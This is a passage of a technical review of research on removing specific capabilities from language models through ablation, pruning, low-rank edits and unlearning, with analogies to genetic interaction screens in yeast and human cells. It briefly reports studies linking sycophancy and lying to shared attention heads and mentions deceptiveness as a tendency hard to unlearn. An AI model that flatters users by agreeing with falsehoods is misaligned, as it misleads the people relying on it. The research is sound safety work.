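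Sycophancy also appears to share heads with lying. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that agreeing with a false statement, stating a falsehood and lying on instruction use the same small set of heads in twelve models from five laboratories. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) found that the direction in a model's activity that best controls sycophancy has little in common with directions that earlier researchers had linked to truthfulness. Both results can be true because one head can write along many directions. If they are, ablating whole heads would affect sycophancy and truthfulness together, but a change along a single direction might affect one without the other.

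### Tasks with a common template

A model can also handle related tasks with the same general plan but different components. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied six formatting instructions, such as writing without commas, adding a title or using only capital letters. The researchers copied the weights of one head or neuron at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and measured how much of the tuned model's internal response to the instruction this restored in the base model.

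The same organisation appeared in all six tasks. Early neurons introduced the instruction's signal, heads in the middle layers collected it and passed it on, and later neurons turned it into output. But the most important heads and neurons for different instructions overlapped little. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 best early neurons for one instruction and tested the model on all six, that instruction usually recovered the most, and the others often recovered in part.

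This result is more encouraging for capability removal than those for heads and blocks, but the experiment's design favours it. Copying weights between two models detects only what instruction tuning changed, so it misses components that both models already had, including any that every task needs. The experiment also shows that the restored neurons help bring a behaviour back, but not that other tasks can do without them.

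### Heads that seemed specific to one relation

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) re-examines a reported case of specific components. After reading "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model becomes more likely to answer "Tokyo", a tendency called *contextual entrainment*. Niu and colleagues (2025) found heads whose ablation reduces this tendency, and argued that these heads were largely specific to the task or relation, such as the relation between a country and its capital.

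Zheng and Shi repeated the search in LLaMA-3.1-8B for 19 relations, including an animal and its class, an object and its colour, and a sport and its equipment. For each relation, they selected the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the right answer. They also ran one search on a mixture of relations. The mixed search shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation search, while two random sets of 80 would share about six. Together, the single-relation searches found 75 of the 80 mixed-search heads, but 19 random selections of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them.

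Ablation gave stronger evidence. Zheng and Shi removed each set of heads and scored it by how much of the distractor's effect this undid. A score of 1 means full recovery, and a higher score means overshooting. The mixed-search heads scored 1.46 on average, slightly above the 1.40 for heads found on the tested relation. Heads that the single-relation searches had rarely selected scored only 0.08. Heads found on one relation were still somewhat specific to it, working better on that relation than on others and slightly better on relations of a similar kind than on unrelated ones.

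The more general heads from the mixed search were also safer to remove. Ablating them hardly affected the model's ability to complete ordinary factual statements, while ablating heads from single-relation searches did more damage. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that the model needs to recall that relation, while a varied search favours heads that contribute to the copying across relations. Varied examples of the target can therefore be as important to a developer as varied control tasks. If every chemistry question in a screen asks for a boiling point, the screen may select components that recall numbers.

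### The microprocessor objection

All these measurements define specificity by the tasks that happen to be in the panel. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, showed how misleading this can be by applying neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip, and treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours. They disabled each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started.

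| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 | 45% |
| One or two games stopped | 385 | 11% |
| All three games stopped | 1,560 | 44% |

The results resemble those of a genetic screen, with a large core set of transistors, a large set that seems unnecessary and a smaller set that matters only in some contexts. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, although each transistor helps carry out a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that any program may use. The other games still started because only that game happened to need the operation during the test, and a fourth game might need it too. A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that it had *Donkey Kong* transistors, which Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

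Yuri Lazebnik had made a similar complaint about molecular biology in 2002. He imagined biologists trying to understand a radio by firing metal particles at many identical radios and noting which damaged part went with which fault.

The head in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B could also easily have been mistaken for a part that reads digits if addition had been the only task in the panel that depended on it. Its more general role became visible only because the panel also included logic and name completion.

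The objection matters less if a developer cares only about the tasks in the panel. Removing a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" does stop *Donkey Kong* and leave *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* running. But people use a language model for far more tasks than any panel includes, and some of those tasks may need the removed component.

A simple calculation shows how little a small panel rules out. Suppose that a fraction $q$ of all the tasks people care about need a certain component, that the experimenter draws $n$ control tasks at random, and that the tests always detect damage. The chance that none of the control tasks reveals the component's wider role is

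$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a tenth of all tasks need a component, there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five control tasks in a panel of six will need it. If removing the component harms none of the five, the experimenter can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 45 per cent of all tasks need it. With 20 unharmed tasks the limit falls to 14 per cent, and with 100 to 3 per cent. Real panels are likely to do worse, because researchers choose tasks that are easy to score, which tend to resemble each other.

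Jonas and Kording's processor could not have contained a real *Donkey Kong* transistor, because a game's program is stored on a separate cartridge. A language model's weights, by contrast, hold both its general machinery and what it has learned about particular subjects, so some parts could be specific to chemistry. Jonas and Kording urge caution in generalising from processors to brains. Their experiment shows that ablation can make a general part look specific, but not how often this happens in a language model.

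### Making the test harder to fool

The most direct remedy is a larger panel of tasks. The calculation above shows the benefit, and Zheng and Shi's comparison of 19 relations shows it in practice, because heads that had seemed specific turned out to be largely general. Adding tasks takes relatively little work once the developer has a short list of candidates for removal, because only those candidates need further testing. But the added tasks help only if they make new demands on the model. For example, twenty more multiple-choice science tests would do little to show whether a component also helps to write code.

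Jonas and Kording propose designing tasks that isolate one operation. They write that disabling transistors could have given more meaningful results if they had been able to make the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. They also suggest looking for a particular circuit, such as an adder, by controlling the inputs and outputs of one region of the chip.

Zheng and Shi's prompts come close to this for language models, because the distractor version is the plain version with one statement added. For chemistry, a developer might pair each calculation with a question that contains the same numbers and chemical names but only requires the model to copy one of them. If removing a component ruins the model's answers to both, that component probably helps the model read or copy the question rather than do chemistry.

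Li and Subramani's results fit the idea that narrow tasks are easier to separate. Addition is perhaps the closest of their six tasks to a single operation, and it was the only one with a clearly specific exclusive set. One task is weak evidence, though. The true-or-false task is about as narrow, but several of the models already scored close to chance on it.

Researchers can also examine what a component does, not only what fails without it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, translated the outputs of attention heads into words and looked for heads whose output names the task. For example, one head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produces words such as "cities" when the model is asked for a country's capital. For 17 tasks, they compared the heads active when the prompt described the task with those active when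 it only gave examples. On average, 73 per cent of a task's heads were the same in both cases. Similar tasks shared many heads, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

The head that produces "cities" also produces "companies" when the task is to name a product's manufacturer. A Jaccard index would count this head as shared, and ablating it could affect both tasks, but its output differs between them. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the content of the output matters by inserting the heads' average output from prompts about capitals into a prompt that gave only a country's name. The model became better at naming the capital, whereas output from the same heads on prompts about currencies did not have this effect. A developer who wanted to remove only one of these abilities would therefore do better to change the head's output for that task than to delete the head.

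These heads look more specific than the circuits of Li and Subramani partly because of how they were selected. A head qualifies only if its output names the task, which excludes attention sinks and other general-purpose heads. The method also works only for components whose output translates into recognisable words, so it would be of limited use for the 14 shared MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B, each of which combines the output of thousands of neurons.

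## Isolating capability-specific parameters by comparing datasets

Even a small language model can have more than a billion weights, too many to ablate one by one and test on a panel of tasks. Researchers instead use the model's ordinary activity to estimate how much each weight or neuron matters. They usually run the model on two datasets, one that exercises the target capability and one that represents everything else, and discount the weights or neurons that are important on both.

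### Ranking neurons by a ratio

Pruning means deleting parts of a model, usually to make it smaller. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it to remove a capability and called the method *selective pruning*. They observed that most neurons output about zero on most text, and reasoned that a neuron matters for a dataset if its activity there is often far from zero. Their most reliable measure of importance was the mean absolute activation,

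$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}|z_n(d)|,$$

where $z_n(d)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at token $d$ of dataset $D$. A neuron's score is the ratio of its importance on the two datasets:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The method deletes the 2 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, measures all activations again in the pruned model, and repeats. Measuring again can catch backup components that become active after earlier deletions.

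A ratio can score a neuron too highly when its activations are small. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, a neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text scores 3, while one that averages 0.02 and 0.001 scores 20. The method would delete the second neuron first, although it does little on either dataset.

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability from several models while preserving their ability on general text. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model they tested, reducing next-token accuracy on code by about 80 per cent also reduced accuracy on general text by about 20 per cent. When they stopped at a 5 per cent loss on general text, accuracy on code had fallen by only about 35 per cent. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

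These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the language models in the main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and were tested on predicting the next token of a program rather than writing a working one. The exception is a result from LLaMA 2 7B, where two rounds of deleting 0.5 per cent of the neurons brought the MMLU score down to zero and raised perplexity above 100,000. Pochinkov and Schoots suspected that they had deleted a few "critical neurons" with very large activations. This fits later work on critical neurons and massive activations, so a high ratio doesn't make a neuron safe to delete.

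### Subtracting one list of weights from another

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, worked with single weights instead of neurons. Their method, MathNeuro, borrows its measure of importance from Wanda, a pruning method that shrinks models by deleting the weights with the lowest scores. The score of the weight that connects input $j$ to neuron $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N}|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j^k\rVert_2,$$

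where $\lVert X_j^k\rVert_2$ measures how active input $j$ is over all the tokens of example $k$. MathNeuro calculates the scores once on maths problems and once on other text. In each layer it lists the top $K$ per cent of weights for each dataset, then removes from the maths list every weight that is also on the general list:

$$T_{\text{maths}} = \text{Top}_K(\text{maths}) \setminus \text{Top}_K(\text{general}).$$

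The invented example below has ten weights, each with a different input, and $K$ is 40 per cent, so each list holds four weights.

| Weight | Size | Input activity, maths | Input activity, general | Maths score | General score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 5 | 5 | **10** | **10** | Shared |
| 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 | **9** | **6** | Shared |
| 3 | 0.5 | 16 | 4 | **8** | 2 | Maths-specific |
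| 4 | 1.0 | 7 | 2 | **7** | 2 | Maths-specific |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5 | 8 | 5 | **8** | General |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | **9** | General |
| 7 | 0.2 | 20 | 1 | 4 | 0.2 | On neither list |
| 8 | 0.4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | On neither list |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | On neither list |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | On neither list |

The result depends on the cutoff. If $K$ were 30 per cent, weight 2 would drop off the general list and count as maths-specific, while weight 4 would drop off the maths list. Weight 7 has by far the most maths-specific input, but the weight itself is too small to be on either list.

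The formula also gives all weights that share an input the same ratio of maths score to general score, because a weight's size is the same on both datasets. Among these weights, the largest tend to appear on both lists and the smallest on neither. MathNeuro therefore tends to select the middle-sized ones, and may spare the largest even when their input is much more active on maths.

Christ and colleagues tested MathNeuro on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used 500 problems from GSM8K to represent maths and 500 examples from either MMLU or RACE, a reading comprehension test, to represent other abilities. Setting the selected weights to zero eliminated the models' ability to solve GSM8K problems. Scores on MMLU and RACE fell about as much as they did when the same number of randomly chosen weights were set to zero.

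Deleting Wanda's top maths weights without the subtraction also eliminated maths ability, but it destroyed the other abilities too. Wanda's effect on maths was the same for every value of $K$ tried from 0.01 to 15 per cent, so its highest-ranked weights are probably ones that the whole model needs. LAPE, which selects neurons by activity alone, gave inconsistent results across models.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the best value of $K$ was 15 per cent. After the subtraction, only 1.5 to 1.8 per cent of the model's weights remained on the maths list, spread fairly evenly over the layers. With at least 100 examples per dataset, the lists from two random samples were about 95 per cent the same. The effect also appeared on three maths tests not used in the selection, while the model mostly kept its performance on five other language and reasoning tests. Christ and colleagues tried eight values of $K$ and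 reported the best one, so the results look somewhat better than a developer could expect in advance.

*LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) later applied the procedure to maths problems in several languages to measure how much the resulting parameter lists overlap, and other researchers have adapted it to programming.

### Training an edit that stays inactive on general text

Selecting weights to delete assumes that each weight belongs either to the target capability or to the rest. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, drop this assumption and train a small correction to every attention and MLP matrix. They use *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original matrix $W_0$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

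$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx.$$

With rank $r = 2$, matrix $A$ reduces the input vector $x$ to two numbers, and $B$ multiplies each number by its own output direction and adds the results. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of this correction. For a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix, the correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

Training has two main aims. The first is to make the model unable to tell a right answer $y^+$ from a wrong one $y^-$, by reducing

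$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \log p(y^+\mid x) - \log p(y^-\mid x).$$

If the model gives "bonjour" a probability of 0.6 and "adios" 0.15 as the French for "hello", the difference between their log probabilities is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. The difference is zero when the two are equally likely, but it can go below zero. Minimizing the formula as written would therefore make the model prefer wrong answers, so something else has to limit the edit.

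The second aim is to keep the edit quiet on general text, through the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{gen}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{gen}}}\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\lVert\frac{\alpha}{r}B_lA_lh_l(x)\Big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activity that enters layer $l$ on text $x$. The penalty does the work of MathNeuro's subtraction. An edit that responds to a direction common in general text has a high cost, so training favours directions that appear mainly in the target task. Two smaller penalties keep the edit's numbers small and push many of them towards zero.

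In Llama-3.2-1B, SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks, including translation, common sense and name completion. Perplexity stayed close to its original 11.1, and the average score on 24 other tasks stayed between 0.47 and 0.50, against 0.50 originally. Eight older ways of finding important components did worse. On name completion, one of them lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. The comparison gives SCALPEL an advantage, because Fu and colleagues trained their edit to preserve performance on general text but only added noise to the components that the older methods found.

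The removal was also partial, and the tests were small. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, a tenth of them for testing, so a single question could change accuracy by 2.5 to 5 points. This may explain why the effect of rank looks erratic. On common sense, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 21 points, but ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by only 3. Fu and colleagues take the success of small edits as evidence that capabilities occupy a few directions in each matrix. But the edit might instead add a signal that hides the right answer while leaving the computation that produces it intact. Retraining the edited model would help distinguish these explanations.

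### Removing common directions before an update

Many unlearning methods change the weights by gradient descent, and damage spreads because different facts produce similar activity inside the model. Suppose that a matrix receives activation $a$ on the fact to be forgotten, and that $g$ is the gradient at its output. The update is approximately

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,g\,a^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. On some other text with activation $b$, the matrix's output then changes by $-\eta\,(a\cdot b)\,g$. The more $a$ and $b$ have in common, the more the update affects the other text.

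In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) calculated the update for forgetting "The capital of France is Paris" and found that it would weaken "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84 per cent as much. Most of the activity reflected what the two sentences share, such as the idea of a capital. The update would weaken more distant facts, such as Mozart's nationality, 4 to 12 per cent as much.

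Their method, CIR, removes what is common from both the activations and the gradients before it multiplies them. It first removes the part of each activation that lies along the average activation $m$, and then the parts along the first $k$ *principal components* $p_i$, the directions in which activations vary most:

$$a' = a - \frac{(a\cdot m)\,m}{\lVert m\rVert^2}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i.$$

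Suppose the activation is (6, 2, 1) for Paris and (6, 2, 0) for Madrid. The ordinary update affects Madrid almost as much as Paris, because the Paris activation has an overlap of 41 with itself and 40 with Madrid's. If the average lies along the first axis and the only principal component along the second, the purified activation for Paris is (0, 0, 1), which has an overlap of 1 with Paris and 0 with Madrid. In practice, Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. They changed only MLP blocks and recalculated the components after each pass through the training text.

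Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks. They stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 per cent. Under that limit, none of the competing methods lowered accuracy by more than one point, so they allowed those methods a rise of 3 per cent. After retraining on related facts, the remaining drop in accuracy with CIR was 80 times that of the best competitor for biology and 30 times for cyberattacks. The conference abstract, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, gives ratios of 30 and 6. These ratios are unstable because the competitors barely lowered accuracy, but all of them favour CIR by a wide margin.

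CIR doesn't need a general dataset, although Sondej and Yang got better results by also training on text to be kept. CIR worked best when they calculated the common directions from the text to be forgotten. This protects whatever those sentences all share, which suits deleting a list of facts but not a skill. If every sentence in the set requires chemical calculation, CIR may treat the ability to calculate as common and spare it. Sondej and Yang see a similar problem with tendencies such as deceptiveness, which may be widespread in training text.

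### What the comparison dataset leaves out

A comparison dataset can protect only the abilities it exercises. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (Kum, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used MathNeuro's subtraction to find weights for programming, but estimated importance from gradients instead of activations and used Wikipedia articles in six languages as the general dataset. The table shows the effect of setting these weights to zero in Llama-3.1-8B. Each control set has the same number of weights, of similar size and in the same matrices.

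| Weights set to zero | Python programming (%) | School maths (%) | Common sense (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| Code set, $K$ = 0.1% | 28.7 | 40.5 | 71.8 | 15.5 |
| Control | 62.2 | 77.0 | 78.0 | 8.5 |
| Code set, $K$ = 0.5% | 0.0 | 18.0 | 68.4 | 15.3 |
| Control | 59.8 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 9.4 |

The smaller code set removed about half of the model's ability in both programming and maths. The larger one removed all of its programming ability and more than three quarters of its maths ability. In two other models, the damage to maths was milder but still greater than the controls caused. Kum and colleagues call the weights "code-biased rather than code-exclusive". Wikipedia articles contain little step-by-step problem solving, so the subtraction was unlikely to protect that ability.

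The perplexity column is more surprising. Kum and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, the kind of text that the subtraction was meant to protect, and it nearly doubled. A weight outside the top 0.5 per cent on Wikipedia can therefore still matter there, especially when millions of such weights are removed at once.

The obvious remedy is to add skills closely related to the target to the comparison data. A developer could make a separate list of weights for maths, logic and each other skill worth keeping, and subtract them all from the target's list. That would leave fewer weights on the target's list, possibly too few to remove the capability. Kum and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how many of the 0.5 per cent would remain after subtracting the maths list.

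Experiments on unlearning by training also suggest that the kind of text used to preserve a model's other knowledge matters more than the amount. *RA$^2$* (2026) reports cutting this text from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, with each passage repeated more often. MMLU scores stayed between 53 and 57 per cent, with no steady decline, but scores on knowledge close to the removed material ranged from 42 to 52 per cent, depending on which passages were used. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that when the original text was replaced with text from a single field, such as social science, most methods lost about 15 percentage points on the knowledge they were supposed to preserve.

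The choice of target dataset can also make importance scores misleading. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually already contains the final answer, so the model only has to copy it, and importance measured on the answer's tokens was therefore almost entirely noise. Mishra then removed about an eighth of the attention heads in two models. GSM8K accuracy was 28 and 32 points lower when the heads to keep were chosen by importance on the answer than when they were chosen by importance on the reasoning. To find the components behind a skill, a developer should measure importance on the tokens the model produces while using that skill.

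### Scoring weights and neurons one at a time

MathNeuro and selective pruning score each weight or neuron separately, as if its importance didn't depend on the others. Mishra tested how well this works for MLP neurons in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by ablating groups of different sizes. The effect of a single neuron was typically a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could detect. Rankings of single neurons from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.06. The correlation rose to 0.37 for groups of 30 neurons and 0.78 for groups of 100.

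A developer also can't predict the damage from ablating a group of neurons by adding up the effects of ablating each one. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, Mishra compared the measured effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of the 100 separate effects. All 50 sums were negative, which would mean that losing the neurons helped the model, but ablating the whole group did harm in 45 cases. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. Those effects were too small to measure, so the sums may also consist largely of accumulated rounding errors.

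This seems to conflict with the lists of Christ and colleagues, which hardly changed from one sample to another, but the two studies measured different things. The activity of a weight's input on maths problems is easy to estimate, so a score based on it is reproducible. But a reproducible score isn't necessarily an accurate measure of what the model would lose without the weight.

Small changes to the model also alter the lists. Kum and colleagues compressed or retrained each of their three models in seven ways and searched for the programming weights again. The new list typically contained about 60 per cent of the old one, and only 22 per cent in the most extreme case, whereas repeating the search on an unchanged model recovered at least 93 per cent. Yet deleting the weights on the old list still eliminated or nearly eliminated programming ability in all 21 altered models. Whether a particular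 weight appears on the list can therefore be largely a matter of chance.

Sondej and Yang found that filtering directions works better than filtering individual weights. They used a third fact, about Rome, to predict which parts of the Paris update would harm the fact about Madrid. When they blocked individual weights, the remaining harm to Madrid was 33 per cent as large as the intended effect on a rephrased statement about Paris. Blocking whole rows and columns of the matrix reduced this to 5 per cent, because the harmful weights shift from fact to fact but stay in the same rows and columns. This is one example from one matrix, but it agrees with the formula for the update, in which every weight in a column shares the same incoming activation.

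Mishra also tried to separate reasoning from general importance by subtracting each component's importance on matched text without reasoning. Ablating the 1 per cent of neurons that scored highest after the subtraction raised the loss on reasoning by 0.42, compared with 0.70 for the top 1 per cent without subtraction and less than 0.09 for random groups. This is a good argument against subtracting when compressing a model to keep its reasoning, but it is less decisive for capability removal. A developer removing a capability would accept a smaller effect on the target in return for much less damage elsewhere, and Mishra's comparison covers only the effect on reasoning.

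### Removing the most selective neurons

Subtraction could also pick out neurons that are more active on the target but do other work as well. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied four Qwen models specialised in maths or programming. They scored each MLP neuron by

$$S_n = \frac{\mu_{\text{target}} - \mu_{\text{other}}}{\sigma_n + \epsilon},$$

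where $\mu$ is the neuron's average activity on each kind of text and $\sigma_n$ is its standard deviation over all the prompts. The other text consisted of questions about short passages and everyday conversation. Deleting the 35 per cent of neurons with the lowest scores left the larger maths model with 58 per cent accuracy on GSM8K, down from 94 per cent.

*Reverse pruning* instead removes the highest-scoring neurons first. The models came close to failure when about 5 per cent were removed and scored zero near 10 per cent. They often fell into loops or produced meaningless text, whereas a model that had lost only its ability to calculate might be expected to write clear but mistaken solutions. The removed neurons were therefore probably not specific to mathematical reasoning or programming.

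These neurons weren't needed for all text either. On the passages and conversations, the models' output stayed fairly similar to that of the intact models, which rules out the general collapse that follows the loss of critical neurons. MathNeuro had a similar effect in Christ and colleagues' examples, where the pruned model's answer to a maths problem was incoherent but its answers to other questions remained readable. Such neurons plausibly help the model write text full of numbers, symbols and intermediate steps, as well as reason about it. Asking the pruned model to copy or summarise a finished solution would test this.

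Siam and colleagues also deliberately avoided contrasting maths and code with each other, because earlier work suggested that the two share structures. That choice is sensible for compressing a maths model, but it leaves out the most informative comparison for a developer who wants to remove one capability and keep the other. That developer needs to find the shared neurons, and the results of Kum and colleagues suggest that there may be many.

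### Feed-forward neurons and whole MLP blocks

Pochinkov and Schoots found that feed-forward (MLP) neurons were usually more specific to a task than *attention neurons*, the individual numbers inside an attention head. The table gives the largest gap they achieved, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Neurons deleted | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
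|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

This is compatible with the later finding that most of the components shared by many tasks are MLP blocks, because a block that every task needs can still contain many neurons that serve only one. Li and Subramani found both patterns in the same models. The size of the deleted components also matters in attention. On a slightly different measure, Pochinkov and Schoots achieved a gap of 37.6 points in OPT-1.3B by deleting attention neurons, but only 15.1 by deleting whole heads.

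Even among neurons, the feed-forward layers had no advantage in Pythia, the only one of the four models trained without *dropout*, which switches off random units during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, so the advantage may not extend to other models trained without it. But the four models also differ in their training data and design, so comparing them can't establish whether dropout is the cause.

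An average also hides how much feed-forward neurons differ from one another. LLaMA 2 7B collapsed suddenly when Pochinkov and Schoots deleted feed-forward neurons, but not when they deleted attention neurons. Feed-forward layers can therefore contain both some of the best candidates for removal and some of the neurons a developer most needs to protect.

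## Measuring what two removals do together

Ablating several components together often does a different amount of damage than the sum of ablating each one alone. Ablating all four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B destroys the model, although ablating any one of them does almost no harm. Geneticists measure the same kind of discrepancy for pairs of genes, and their measure needs only small changes to work for models.

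### The interaction score

Geneticists express a cell's *fitness*, $f$, as its growth relative to that of the intact cell, so 1 is normal growth and 0 is death. If two losses act independently, each should reduce growth by the same proportion whether or not the other has happened. The expected fitness after both is therefore the product of the two separate values, and the interaction score is the difference between what happens and what one would expect:

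$$\varepsilon = f_{ab} - f_a \times f_b.$$

Suppose cells grow at 0.9 of the normal rate without gene $a$ and at 0.8 without gene $b$. Cells without either gene should grow at $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ of the normal rate. If they actually grow at 0.10, then $\varepsilon = 0.10 - 0.72 = -0.62$.

A negative score often means that the two genes belong to parallel routes to the same result, so the cell can cope with losing either one but not both. In the extreme case, called synthetic lethality, losing both kills the cell. A positive score means that losing both does less harm than expected, as when two genes are steps of one route and losing the second changes nothing once the first is gone. If losing either gene reduces fitness to 0.8 and losing both also leaves it at 0.8, the score is $0.8 - 0.64 = +0.16$.

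The sign of an interaction is only a clue to how the genes are arranged. Usaj, Tan and colleagues (2017) note in *TheCellMap.org* that positive interactions often connect parts of the same nonessential protein complex. But the vast majority of positive interactions in yeast connect genes that do not share a pathway, and these tend to reflect general problems with cell division or protein upkeep.

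### Maps of yeast and human genes

Yeast can usually still grow after losing a single gene, which suggests that cells have many ways to compensate for the loss. To find them, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016), in *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, used robots to breed about 23 million double mutants covering 5,416 genes. They found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions, so roughly 4 per cent of the pairs interacted. By the standard cutoffs, a pair interacts if its p-value is below 0.05 and its score is above 0.08 or below -0.08. In the example above, growth of 0.63 instead of 0.72 would meet the score cutoff, so a negative interaction can be far from lethal.

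Deleting an essential gene kills the cell, so researchers can't measure how much a second deletion would slow its growth. Costanzo and colleagues therefore weakened 868 essential genes with mutations that disrupt a gene more as the temperature rises, and grew the cells at a temperature where the genes still partly worked. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as nonessential ones. By analogy, a language model's shared components might also have the most interactions, and an experimenter could measure those interactions by ablating the components only partly. Both ideas still need testing on models.

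In April, the University of Bonn (2026) announced a first draft of a human map from a team led by Maximilian Billmann. The map, *Global genetic interaction network of a human cell maps conserved principles*, covers about 4 million gene pairs in HAP1, a human cell line with a single set of chromosomes. The researchers made cell lines that each lacked one of 222 chosen genes and ran a genome-wide knockout screen on each, rather than test all of the roughly 150 million possible pairs of the 17,297 genes in the library. They found about 89,000 interactions. *Conserved principles of genetic networks revealed through global mapping of genetic interactions* (Andrews, 2026) reports that these include thousands of extreme cases of synthetic lethality and *suppression*, where a second loss repairs harm done by the first.

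Gene pairs that interact negatively in human cells were more likely than chance to do so in yeast too, but positive interactions showed no such pattern. Negative interactions therefore seem to be the better guide to how cells in general are organised.

### Synthetic lethality in cancer treatment

The best-known medical use of synthetic lethality involves the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which help cells repair breaks through both strands of their DNA. Some people inherit one faulty copy of either gene, and a tumour can grow from a cell that has also lost the working copy. Drugs called PARP inhibitors take the place of the second knockout by blocking enzymes that help repair single-strand damage. When a cell copies its DNA, the unrepaired damage can turn into double-strand breaks. Healthy cells can repair these because they still have a working copy of the BRCA gene, but the tumour cells can't,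 and many die.

This combination is lethal only in some circumstances. A tumour can become resistant if a further mutation restores the BRCA gene. Cells without BRCA1 can also regain much of their ability to repair double-strand breaks by losing another gene, TP53BP1.

Many interactions between genes depend on what else the cell has available. Wolf, Leippe and colleagues (2025), in *The genetic interaction map of the human solute carrier superfamily*, knocked out pairs of genes for transporters, the proteins that carry substances across cell membranes. Humans have about 450 of these transporters, many with overlapping functions, and a typical cell makes just over 200. If only two of a cell's transporters import a certain nutrient, losing both could kill the cell, but not if it makes a third that imports the nutrient or grows in a medium where it doesn't need the nutrient. *Large-scale mapping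 of environmental-genetic interactions* (2026) notes that most studies of links between genes cover only the usual laboratory conditions.

In a model, the task corresponds to these conditions. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes removing pairs of units from a small network that recognised handwritten digits. Removing one pair made the network misclassify more than half of the images in one class that it had still recognised after losing either unit alone. The study also found that a double removal improved recognition of one class by more than the two single removals would predict. An interaction score for a pair of components therefore applies only to the task on which it was measured.

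### Parallel, serial and additive components

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of logic gate. In an OR gate, either of two inputs is enough to activate a later component; in an AND gate, both are needed; and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately. The table shows performance for an ideal version of each gate with two components, A and B. The bottom rows give the interaction score for two definitions of the expected result, the product $f_a f_b$ and the additive expectation $f_a + f_b - 1$, which subtracts both losses from 1.

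| Components left | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score, additive expectation** | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| **Score, multiplicative expectation** | −1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The OR column shows synthetic lethality. A screen that ablates one component at a time would detect both components of an AND gate but neither component of an OR gate.

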